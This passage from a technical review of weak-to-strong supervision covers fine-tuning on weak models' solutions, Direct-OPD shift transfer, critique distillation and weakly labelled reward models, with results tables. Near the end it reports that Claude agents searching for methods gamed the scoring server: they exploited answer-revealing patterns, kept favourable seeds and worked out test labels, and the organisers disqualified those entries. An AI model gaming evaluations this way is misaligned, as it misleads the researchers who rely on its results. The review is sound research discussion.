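| 7B (maths version) | 0.5B | 32.2% | 60.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% | 80.2% |
| 7B (maths version) | 1.5B | 59.0% | 60.2% | 71.2% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| 14B | 1.5B | 59.0% | 62.2% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 80.6% |
| 14B | 7B | 77.8% | 62.2% | 80.0% or 78.8% | 80.8% | 80.6% |
| 32B | 14B | 80.6% | 60.4% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 82.2% |

(The paper gives two figures for the 14B student with all of the 7B model's solutions. The GRPO score for the 32B student follows from the ratios it reports.)

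According to the paper's abstract, weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning. That figure is for the 7B student with the 1.5B supervisor and the answer key. Without the key, the student recovered 58%. The measure is PGR with the GRPO-trained student as the ceiling. As before, it can be positive even when training makes the student worse. Training on all of the 0.5B model's solutions lowered the 7B student's score by eight points, but its PGR was 41% because it still finished well above the 0.5B model.

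In the table's last two rows, the supervisor was smaller than the student but performed better. The 7B supervisor scored 77.8% and the 14B student 62.2% before training. This setup is closer to ordinary distillation, in which a model learns from a more capable one, than to a person supervising a superhuman system. The 7B student with the 1.5B supervisor is closest to the intended problem, because the student was slightly ahead at the start. It gained 11 points.

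Yuan and colleagues report that, for this pair, training on correct solutions only was 25 times faster than GRPO. However, the supervisor had already been trained by reinforcement learning with checked answers on MATH problems, possibly including some of the questions it then solved for the student. As in the 2023 experiments, the supervisor's training used correct answers. A group without an answer key would need another way to make the small model good at reasoning.

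### What matters in the supervisor

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the form of a supervisor's reasoning matters more than the supervisor's size or accuracy. They compared the 1.5B supervisor, after reinforcement learning, with a 32B model that had none. On AMC, a set of 40 competition questions, the 32B model scored 42.5% and the 1.5B model 27.5%. But the 7B student learned more from the 1.5B model, scoring 52.5% on AMC and 71.2% on MATH, compared with 40.0% and 67.2% when it learned from the 32B model. Among supervisors without reinforcement learning, increasing the size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters made no meaningful difference to the student.

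The accuracy of the supervisor's solutions still matters. Removing wrong ones raised the 7B student's MATH score by 17 points with the 0.5B supervisor and by 8 with the 1.5B one. It barely helped the 32B student with the 14B supervisor, most of whose solutions were presumably right. Improving the supervisor also brought smaller and smaller gains. For the 32B student on MATH, moving from a 1.5B to a 7B supervisor improved accuracy by 11.4%, and moving to a 32B one added 0.4%.

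The effect of length is harder to isolate. After training on the 1.5B model's solutions, the 7B student's answers on AMC grew from an average of 883 to 1,546 tokens, compared with 1,122 after GRPO. Longer working gives a model more room to check itself, but the team did not vary length separately from the supervisor's training. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on maths solutions that averaged 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens, and the longest set gave the best results with the standard training loss. The long solutions also contained more backtracking, with words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so length was not the only difference between the sets.

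*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also supports the emphasis on form. It reports that Llama models learned substantially from reinforcement learning with scarce or noisy rewards only if they had first been fine-tuned on explicit reasoning. Fine-tuning on final answers alone was not enough.

Yu and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that such training brings out what a student already knows. They collected 444 problems that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, which has had no fine-tuning, already solved at least seven times out of eight. Training the model on solutions to those problems improved its scores on separate tests about as much as training it on 3,000 random problems, even though it is unlikely to have learned new mathematics from problems it could already solve.

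### Whether faulty steps limit the method

A filter that compares final answers cannot detect mistakes in the intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to check for such mistakes in a sample of the solutions that had passed their filter. For Gemma-2b on GSM8K, 88% of the solutions had the right final answer but only 73% were free of errors, so about one right answer in six came from a solution with a faulty step. They acknowledge that they did not study supervision of individual steps, and that errors within the solutions limited improvement in their early experiments.

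Yang and colleagues' figures suggest that something else held the student back more than errors in the weak model's solutions did. The student's own solutions to the same questions had the same final answers by construction, and 74% were free of errors, within one point of the weak model's share. Training on them gave 59.2%, against 42.9% for the weak model's solutions. Such a small difference in errors cannot plausibly explain a 16-point gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own.

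The 2026 results with newer models also suggest that faulty steps are not the main limit. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small post-trained model, write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, then trained base models on either the right or the wrong ones. Students that saw only wrong solutions kept 94.7% of the gain on maths tests. They also didn't learn the wrong answers to the training problems. After training only on wrong solutions, the 4-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on those problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on right ones.

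This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, where a 0.5B supervisor's bad solutions made a 7B student worse. Those solutions were probably worse than the ones here. When a capable model fails a hard problem, its attempt may be long and mostly sound, with one slip. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that early errors typically carry through to the end of a solution, so a single slip can spoil the final answer while most of the working is still a reasonable example to follow. A very weak supervisor is more likely to choose the wrong method from the start. *Shape of Thought* (2025) also found that wrong solutions can be good training data, in some cases better than solutions written by people, but its wrong solutions came from a more capable model.

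Models fail mostly on hard problems, which complicates these comparisons. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared 1,000 reasoning traces with the 421 of them that had correct answers, and found that keeping only the correct ones had mainly removed long, exploratory attempts at difficult questions. Wrong solutions may therefore be useful partly because they cover harder questions and contain longer reasoning, which could mask the harm from their errors.

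Nearly every filter in these experiments checks the final answer. To measure directly how much faulty steps harm the student, researchers would have to take one set of weak solutions, correct only the faulty steps in half of them, and train two copies of the same student on the two versions. They would also need to grade the students' working, because all the accuracies in this section are based on final answers. A student that had learned its supervisor's faulty steps but still reached the right answer would be marked correct.

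## Passing on a weak model's training gains and critiques

Several methods from 2026 avoid the drawbacks of fine-tuning on a weak model's solutions by never training the strong model to reproduce the weak model's text. Some take the change that training made in a small model and apply only that change to a larger one. Critique distillation has the weak model comment on the strong model's answers, then trains the strong model to answer as if it had read the comments.

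### The difference between a tuned and an untuned model

Suppose a developer trains a small model by reinforcement learning and keeps a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before the training. Both copies assign a probability to any piece of text, so the developer can compute

shift = ln(probability after training / probability before training)

The shift is positive for text that training made more likely and negative for text it made less likely. The developer can compute the shift for text that a larger model wrote and use it as a score for training that model.

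For example, suppose a model has just finished a calculation and can continue in three ways.

| Next step | Small model before | Small model after | Shift | Large model | Large model with the shift applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the result | 10% | 30% | +1.10 | 40% | 69.4% |
| State the answer | 60% | 55% | −0.09 | 55% | 29.2% |
| Guess | 30% | 15% | −0.69 | 5% | 1.4% |

The last column shows each of the large model's probabilities multiplied by the small model's after-to-before ratio (3, 0.92 and 0.5), then rescaled to add up to 100%. Copying the trained small model would have made the large model worse, because it would have checked its result 30% of the time instead of 40% and guessed 15% of the time instead of 5%.

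Rearranging the tilting formula, as in DPO, shows that the shift equals the score the small model trained on, rescaled, plus a constant for each question. Applying the shift to a large model should then have the same effect as training it on that score. The formula assumes that the small model's training used a KL penalty and reached the best possible policy. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, but they set the penalty to zero when they trained small models themselves. The formula is therefore a reason to try the method, but experiments have to show whether it works.

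Feng and colleagues credit an earlier method, weak-to-strong preference optimization, with reusing the score implicit in a small model trained on preferences. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) used a teacher's pre-training copy as the reference when distilling a larger model into a smaller one. Other methods use the same log-ratio, between a trained model and its reference, to guide a large model as it generates text, without training it.

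### Direct On-Policy Distillation

In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards a teacher's. This works badly when the teacher is weaker than the student. Feng and colleagues tried it with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, the teacher scored 51.3%. The student scored 56.7% before distillation and about 50% afterwards.

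Their method, Direct-OPD, keeps the student's own solutions but scores each token by the shift between the teacher's two checkpoints. At each position it looks at the student's 16 likeliest next tokens and minimises

loss = −(sum over positions and candidate tokens of [p × shift] × ln π(token)) + α × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is the student in training, π₀ is its starting point, and p is the student's current probability for the token, rescaled over the 16 candidates. Training treats the product in square brackets as a fixed number. Each token gets credit only for its own shift, not for what follows, so the method only approximates training on whole solutions.

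The penalty strength α is hard to choose in advance because the size of the shift depends on how far the small model's training went. Feng and colleagues therefore raise α by 1% whenever the average shift in a batch is positive and lower it by 1% when it is negative, within fixed limits.

The main teacher was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the R1-based model, taken before and after another group trained it with reinforcement learning. The scores below are averages over 32 attempts per problem.

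| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 28.5% | 24.0% |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before → after Direct-OPD | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
| R1-based 7B model, before → after | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, before → after | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |

In the best-known result, Qwen3-1.7B gained ten points, but it started slightly below its teacher. The lower two rows show proper weak-to-strong cases, because both students were better than the trained small model before Direct-OPD and still improved. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a five-point gain equals about one and a half problems.

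Feng and colleagues report that the gain for Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 processors, against at least a week on 32 for a project that trained the same model directly. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the small model. Their own side-by-side test is fairer. In it, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 processors for the 1.5B model and about 320 hours for the 7B model. If both runs used 32 processors, training the 7B model directly took about 10,240 processor-hours, while training the 1.5B model and transferring its gains took about 5,150, including 32 for the transfer. The transfer method therefore uses about half the compute for one student, and saves more if several large models reuse the same small run.

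The indirect route was also more accurate for the same number of reinforcement learning steps. In a separate test, training Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps and then transferring the gains to Qwen3-4B brought the larger model to 63.5% on AIME 2025, the same score as reinforcement learning on the 4B model itself.

### Which changes carry over

The method depends on how the two small models differ. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied shifts from different pairs to the same student, Qwen3-8B, which averaged 18.4% on eight sets of competition problems.

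| Pair that supplied the shift | Gap between the pair | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after and before reinforcement learning | 26.9 points | 26.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B after and before fine-tuning | 18.2 points | 18.2 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B after and before reinforcement learning | 16.2 points | 9.8 points |
| Untuned Qwen3-4B and untuned Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9 points | 3.4 points |

The gap between a pair's two models carried over well when it came from training on the task, but poorly when it came from model size. Compatibility between the models also mattered. Shifts from Qwen3 pairs had almost no effect on students from the older Qwen2.5 family, changing their scores by −2.5 to +2.7 points. Replacing the pair's untuned model with a small Qwen2.5 model raised those students' scores by 2.3 to 6.7 points.

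All the trained small models in Wu and colleagues' comparison scored higher than the untrained 8B student, so they were smaller than the student but not weaker. The same is true of the teacher in *Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a 4B model whose gains were transferred to students with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. The trained 4B model averaged 56.1% on seven maths tests, and the untrained students 26% to 28%. Ordinary distillation, which copies the 4B model, raised the students to between 51% and 56%, and Direct-OPD raised them to between 54% and 58%. Copying works well when the teacher is this much better than its students, so these results provide little evidence about the weak-to-strong case. The best evidence for that case is still the two students in Feng and colleagues' experiments that began ahead of their teacher.

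The shift can also be misleading. Suppose one copy of the small model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other copy gives it one in 100,000. The shift is ln 10, or 2.3, twice the largest shift in the example above, even though the small model would almost never write that token. Feng and colleagues warn that a student under a weak KL penalty can drift into text where the ratio is large but meaningless. The student is then exploiting errors in a proxy reward, although no judge or reward model is involved. In their experiments, a higher average shift during training did not reliably go with higher accuracy. Training on longer solutions also gave worse results, 45.6% with 6,000 tokens against 48.8% with 2,000, and they suggest that the shift is less reliable late in a solution.

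Hou and colleagues reduce this noise with a third checkpoint from the middle of the small model's training. They ignore the shift in token preferences where the early and late halves of training moved them in opposite directions, and scale it down where the halves partly agree. The method needs no answer key and added 1.6 to 2.2 points to the maths averages.

### Learning from a weak model's critiques

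A critic can give useful feedback on an attempt at a problem without being able to solve it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the strong model writes an answer, the weak model comments on it, and the strong model revises its answer in light of the comment. The comment can be as general as noting that the answer overlooks a condition.

The first test of weak critiques involved no training. It paired Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, with a 3.8-billion-parameter version as its critic. The critiques raised Phi-4's accuracy from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. With Qwen3 models on 60 AIME problems, a critic that scored 40.0% by itself raised the strong model from 71.7% to 75.0%,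 a gain of two problems.

The gains look larger when a question counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. By that measure, the GPQA score rose from 83.8% to 90.4%. But random guessing on four-option questions would score 99%, so anything that makes a model vary its answers can raise its score.

The experiment also lacks a run in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique. On IFEval, Jin and colleagues tried reusing critiques that had turned a right answer wrong, where such critiques existed. The 16-attempt score was still 88.0%, compared with 90.8% for ordinary critiques and 77.8% for no revision. Much of the IFEval gain may therefore come from having a second try. On GPQA, however, the harmful critiques left the model at 83.3%, slightly below its score without any critique.

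Jin and colleagues' training method, on-policy critique distillation, aims to make the improvement permanent. For each question, the strong model writes eight answers, the weak model critiques each one, and the strong model revises. A critique survives the filter only if it passes two checks:

keep = (the revised answer is correct) × (the critique is relevant and useful as guidance)

Each factor is 1 or 0. The second check rules out vague critiques unrelated to the improvement, which the first check alone would accept.

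The strong model then serves as its own teacher. A frozen copy reads the question together with the critique, while the copy in training reads only the question. Both assign probabilities to each token of the original answer, and the loss is

loss = sum over tokens of KL(student without the critique ‖ frozen copy with the critique)

Suppose the original answer stated its conclusion early, and the student gave that step a probability of 70%. The frozen copy, which also sees a critique pointing out a missing case, gives it 30%, and training pulls the student towards 30%. The weak model's critique affects the target, but the probabilities all come from the strong model, so the student doesn't learn to write like its critic. The cycle repeats with new answers and new critiques as the student changes.

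On IFEval, the trained Phi-4 model rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and kept almost all of that gain to the end of training. The reasoning result is much less reliable. Qwen3-4B, with Qwen3-1.7B as its critic, trained on 129 GPQA questions and was tested on 121 others. Its accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% after the sixth pass through the data, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The gain was about five questions at the peak and about one at the end. Jin and colleagues report the peak, which they chose using the test scores.

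The reported experiments do not include a student trained on the weak model's answers, or one trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions. The reinforcement learning comparison matters because the filter depends on checking whether the revised answer is correct, and anyone who can check that could reward the strong model for correct answers directly. The method would be most useful where no such check exists, but there the filter would need a substitute, such as a majority vote or a weak judge. A critique that led the strong model to replace a right answer with a plausible wrong one could then pass the filter.

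### When the weak model is an earlier version of the student

Weak-driven learning has a similar name but addresses a different problem. In the method of Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, the weak model is an earlier checkpoint of the strong one, and both train on correct solutions. For each token, the method mixes the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

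mixed logits = λ × strong logits + (1 − λ) × weak logits

Training then raises the mixture's probability for the correct token. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the strong model gives the wrong one a probability of 1.8% while the weak model gives it 27%. With λ at 0.5, the mixture gives it 7.6%. Training pushes a wrong token down in proportion to its probability, and half of that push reaches the strong model, so the strong model gets about twice the correction it would get from ordinary fine-tuning. After the same two passes through the data, this raised Qwen3-4B's average on seven maths tests from 64.2% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's from 66.9% to 72.8%.

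The weak model is not a supervisor here, because the target is always the correct token and there would be no training signal without the answer key. As with the rejected answers in Yang and colleagues' preference pairs, the weak model's mistakes are useful because something else has already identified them as mistakes. But when an outside supervisor is weaker than the student, nobody can say which of the supervisor's judgements are wrong.

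### Cheap supervision and unreliable supervision

In the experiments by Feng and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, the small models learned from rewards that a program could verify, such as whether the final number matched the known answer. The supervision was reliable, and it was quick to produce because a small model generates practice solutions faster than a large one. These experiments show that a less capable model can pass a good training signal to a more capable one, but they don't test a signal that was wrong from the start.

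The theory gives no reason to expect protection from a wrong signal, because a shift that recovers the score the small model trained on also recovers the errors in that score. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint removes mistakes the small model made before training, but not mistakes that training rewarded. If a faulty judge had taught the small model in the example to guess 60% of the time instead of 30%, the shift for guessing would be positive, and a large model that rarely guessed would learn to guess more.

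This kind of failure occurs even in ordinary distillation. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranked a student's first answers by how highly the teacher scored them. With the same trained 1.5B teacher that Feng and colleagues used, higher-scoring answers were more often correct. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, rare pathological answers got high scores, and training made them common. In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues note that a teacher can also give high probability to plausible but wrong solutions, and they use a verifier to decide when to trust it. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) drops any solution where the teacher's signal contradicts the verified outcome. Both methods need a reliable verifier, which a weak supervisor was meant to replace.

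A small model might still pass on fewer errors than its judge makes. If it is too weak to write the answers that fool the judge, its training never rewards them, and the shift it passes on may not favour them. Researchers could test this by training a small model against a judge with a known false-positive rate, transferring the shift to one copy of a large model, and training a second copy directly against the same judge. If the first copy had higher true accuracy at the same KL distance from the starting point, the small model would have filtered out some of the judge's errors.

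## Training strong reward models on weak preference labels

A weak supervisor can also simply choose the better of two answers written by other models. Developers can use many of these choices to train a reward model, which scores a policy's answers during reinforcement learning. In the experiments below, the strong student is the reward model. Researchers hope it will judge answers better than the weak model that labelled its data, and well enough for developers to train a policy against it.

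### How weak labels replace human ones

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the reward model's two scores, so the formula given earlier shortens to

probability that A is better = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A score difference of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

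With human labels, every pair has a winner, and training minimises −ln(the probability the reward model gives that winner). In the weak-to-strong version, Burns and colleagues trained a small model on half of the human comparisons and had it label the other half. Its label for a pair is a probability, q, which comes from the same formula applied to its own scores. The strong student then minimises

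loss = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the student's probability for the same pair. Suppose the weak model scores A 0.4 above B, so q is about 60%, and the student scores A 2 points above B, so p is 88%. The loss is 0.93, and it would drop to its minimum of 0.67 if the student cut its difference to 0.4. Training therefore pushes the student to be as unsure as its supervisor, even where its confidence was justified.

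*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a variant that labels the answer the weak reward model scores higher as chosen and the other as rejected. This discards the weak model's confidence, so a 51% preference counts as much as a 99% one.

### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues ran this experiment on the comparison data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The results were the poorest of their three settings. Plain fine-tuning usually gave a PGR of about 10%, and almost never above 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

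Bootstrapping made no difference in reward modelling. It helps when performance gap recovered (PGR) is higher for small steps between models than for large ones, as on chess, but in reward modelling PGR was about equally low for both.

Generative fine-tuning before training on weak labels helped more. The student learned to predict the text of the conversations and both replies in each comparison pair, without being told which reply people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, measured against a strong ceiling that had gone through the same stage. Burns and colleagues note that this stage may leak information, since some of the replies may have come from people or from stronger models. When they also "cheated" by using correct labels to choose when to stop training, PGR reached about 30% to 40%.

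Burns and colleagues did not establish why results were so much worse for reward modeling than for the language tasks. The gain from generative fine-tuning suggests that pretrained models represent what people like in a chatbot's reply less prominently than, say, whether a film review is positive. But this extra stage may have helped simply by making the student familiar with the chat format.

### When the preferences change

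The 2023 team tested its reward models on comparisons from the same source as the training data. In use, a reward model has to score replies to other kinds of request, in other styles, for people with other standards. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how well weakly supervised reward models perform in these new conditions in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*.

The experiments used three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets. Each reward model was trained on one dataset, then tested on it and, without further training, on the other two in its group. The datasets differ in several ways, including reply length and labeling method. Preferred replies average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. Anthropic Helpful's labels come from people choosing the better reply, HelpSteer3's from several annotators grading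 each pair, and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4 ratings. The weak supervisors were a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each paired with an 8-billion-parameter student from the same family.

The table gives the accuracy of the Llama reward models that trained on HelpSteer3. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
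|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Student, weak labels | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Student, weak labels with anchoring | 77.6% | 71.8% | 61.2% |
| Strong model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| Strong model, original labels of the test dataset | 79.3% | 77.3% | 72.6% |

The plainly trained student was right on three-quarters of the HelpSteer3 pairs but did little better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. Weak labels don't explain most of that drop, because the strong model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also lost 18 points between the two datasets. Across all 24 transfers in the study, plainly trained students scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained on the test dataset. Training on the source dataset's original labels would have closed only about 1.2 points of that gap.

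Le and colleagues found that accuracy fell outside the training dataset for weak and strong models alike, but the plainly trained student kept its advantage over its weak supervisor. Its lead averaged 1.2 points on the dataset it had trained on and 2.4 points on the others, and it was ahead in 22 of the 24 transfers. They describe their result as success on the training dataset that fails to carry over, which fits the absolute accuracy but not the student's advantage. The loss of accuracy would still harm a policy trained against the reward model, whatever its cause.

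The Qwen3 results are less informative about weak supervision because the weak supervisor often scored almost as high as the strong ceiling. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the harmlessness datasets, the weak supervisor scored 87.97% and the strong ceiling 88.05%, a difference of one pair out of 1,222. One method's PGR there was 1,538%.

The confidence loss, which had produced the best-known result of 2023, barely helped on preferences. It left the average shortfall on new datasets at 6.3 points instead of 6.4, and accuracy on the training dataset was slightly lower than with plain training. Le and colleagues did better with a method they call anchoring. They suspected that training on one dataset's weak labels pulls a strong model's internal representations towards features peculiar to that dataset. Their method therefore adds a penalty:

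loss = weak-label loss + λ × average squared distance from the original model's activations

The activations are the numbers in the model's last layer as it reads each token of a reply. The method compares them with those of a frozen copy of the student from before training. With λ at 0.0001, the average shortfall on new datasets fell to 5.5 points, close to the 5.2 that remained with the original labels. Training took about 14% longer.

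Even with anchoring, the Qwen3 student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its supervisor's 59.4%. The strong model trained on the original labels also fell short, at 58.4%. Le and colleagues tried three values of λ, and the smallest did best or tied for best in every comparison, so a still smaller value might work better. They also tried a simpler penalty on changes to the model's weights, which gave a larger gain on UltraFeedback and a smaller one on Anthropic Helpful. Keeping the student near its starting point clearly helps, but the experiments do not establish that drifting representations caused the failures, because the datasets differ in length, style and labelling at the same time.

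### Claude agents searching for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a far higher PGR on preference data in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.), which used AI agents to search for better training methods. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test data also included pairs from two other benchmarks.

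Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, eliciting the strong model's own judgement without labels, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000. Each copy started with a different, loosely worded research direction. In a run without those directions, the copies converged on similar ideas and scored almost triple the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

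Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The one that scored 0.93 begins with the student's internal activations. It looks for a direction in them that gives consistent verdicts when the two replies swap places, which requires no labels. Such a direction separates better from worse replies without showing which side is which, so the weak labels settle that by majority. The student then trains on weak labels, mostly those that agree with the direction. In the last stage, the method makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that raise

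fitness = average of [1 − |p − (1 − p′)|] × |2p − 1|

p is the student's probability that the reply shown first is better, and p′ is that probability after the two replies are swapped. A student that gives 90% in one order and 10% in the other earns 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A student that gives 90% to whichever reply comes first earns 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Sixteen copies trained this way vote on the final answer.

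The second method, at 0.78, estimates how far to trust each weak label. It asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, in several wordings and both orders, and learns from the pattern of agreements how often the weak model errs on pairs of each kind. Bayes' rule then combines the two opinions. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, and the weak model picks B on a kind of pair where it is right 60% of the time. The probability that A is better becomes

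(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%

so the training label still favours A. The student trains on these combined labels, replaces the untrained model as the source of the first opinion, and the cycle runs again.

Both methods rely heavily on what the strong model already knows and use the weak labels partly to direct that knowledge, as in the original idea of weak-to-strong generalization. They should therefore fail where the strong model lacks the relevant knowledge. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to judging whether maths solutions and computer programs were correct, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code. It depended on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer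 on code.

Wen and colleagues adapted the method based on Bayes' rule to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data on which chat replies people found helpful. The best version gained half a percentage point, which is within the noise. The Sonnet base model's preferences between replies were too faint to correct the weak labels. The team had only asked it for a one-token choice between A and B, and suspects that other approaches, such as letting it reason first, might have drawn out stronger preferences. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical post identifies it as the one that scored 0.78, so nobody has reported how the highest-scoring method performs at that scale.

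The 0.97 should also be discounted because, although the agents never saw the correct labels, they could submit unlimited sets of predictions to a server that scored them against those labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this had in effect turned the test set into a validation set, used to choose between methods. A supervisor who lacked the correct labels could not have run this search. Some agents also gamed the score by exploiting patterns in the maths and code data that gave away the answers without any weak supervision, keeping whichever random seeds scored well, and using the server's responses to work out some of the test labels. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, and Wen and colleagues say that none of them had predicted the tricks. They had chosen chat data for the main search because it offered fewer shortcuts. The results on maths and code are better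 evidence for the methods than the 0.97 is, since the agents had not developed the methods on that data.

These students need a further step to become usable reward models. They take both replies as input together, so the order of the replies could affect their outputs. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each reply separately, so order cannot matter. Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO need one score per answer, and Le and colleagues note that models that only compare pairs of replies are less suited to such uses.

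### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough

All three teams measured the student's accuracy on held-out pairs. In real weak supervision, nobody would have correct labels for those pairs. Developers could only measure agreement with the weak supervisor, and a student that reproduced all of the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, would score highest.

Even with correct labels, accuracy measures a reward model only on the answers in the test set, and a policy moves away from its starting answers during training. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) accounts for this in its definition of a good reward model, which assumes that the learned score ranks pairs of answers much as the true score does when both are typical of the starting policy, but assumes nothing about unusual answers.

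Suppose a reward model ranks every pair of replies correctly, except that it gives the highest score to any reply with an invented citation. If 1% of the starting policy's replies contain one, about 2% of random pairs include such a reply, so the reward model's accuracy is about 98%. If a system draws four replies and keeps the one with the highest score, it returns an invented citation about 4% of the time. If it draws a hundred, it does so about 63% of the time. The rate of invented citations rises with the amount of optimisation, even though the reward model and its accuracy stay the same.

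Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score differences. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but in the tilting formula it has the same effect as doubling the optimisation strength β. Ranking the wrong response higher counts as one error whether the score gap is 0.01 or 3, although a policy can increase its score far more by exploiting the larger gap.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that two errors can even have opposite effects, depending on the policy's starting point. They study a simplified policy with a single question, a fixed list of answers and exact updates. In the simplest version, each answer has an internal score (its logit) that determines its probability, and training changes it at the rate

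push on an answer = its current probability × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the policy gives a mediocre answer 50% of the time, a bad one 49% and the best one 1%.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push under true reward | Push if the mediocre answer scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.5 | +0.120 | −0.005 |
| Bad | 49% | 0 | −0.127 | −0.005 |
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.007 | +0.010 |

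Under the true reward, the mediocre answer gains 16 times as fast as the best one because it is more common. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. If a reward model wrongly treats the mediocre answer as no better than the bad one, only the best answer gains and the policy avoids this stall, even though ranking accuracy would count the reward model's judgment as a mistake.

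They also identify errors that do little harm. If an answer scores below the policy's starting average, training generally pushes it down even if its exact score is wrong. Errors on answers that the starting policy almost never gives also have a negligible effect. This is consistent with the earlier result that rarity gives little protection, because Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a training run of fixed length. The maximum starting share it allows for those answers shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. Making an error ten times rarer therefore extends the guarantee by only a fixed amount of training, in line with the logarithm in the tilting formula.

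In existing measurements, a reward model's accuracy predicts results better under light optimisation than under heavy optimisation. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 113 reward models and found that its accuracy scores strongly predicted how well a reward model picked the best of several answers, a light form of optimisation. In reinforcement learning, which optimises more heavily, the result also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. Shang and colleagues designed versions of ranking accuracy that weight each error by its likely harm to training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually tracked the quality of the trained policy better than plain accuracy did, but the relationship was sometimes still weak.

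The evidence on reward models trained on weak labels covers only light optimization. Le and colleagues had their Llama students pick the best of four replies to UltraFeedback prompts, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The student trained on UltraFeedback without anchoring ranked 76% of pairs correctly and found the best reply 54% of the time. Anchoring raised its rate of finding the best reply to 55%, and raised that of the student trained on HelpSteer3 from 45% to 49%. Le and colleagues leave training a policy against these reward models to future work, as did Burns and colleagues in 2023.

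## Reinforcement learning against a weak judge
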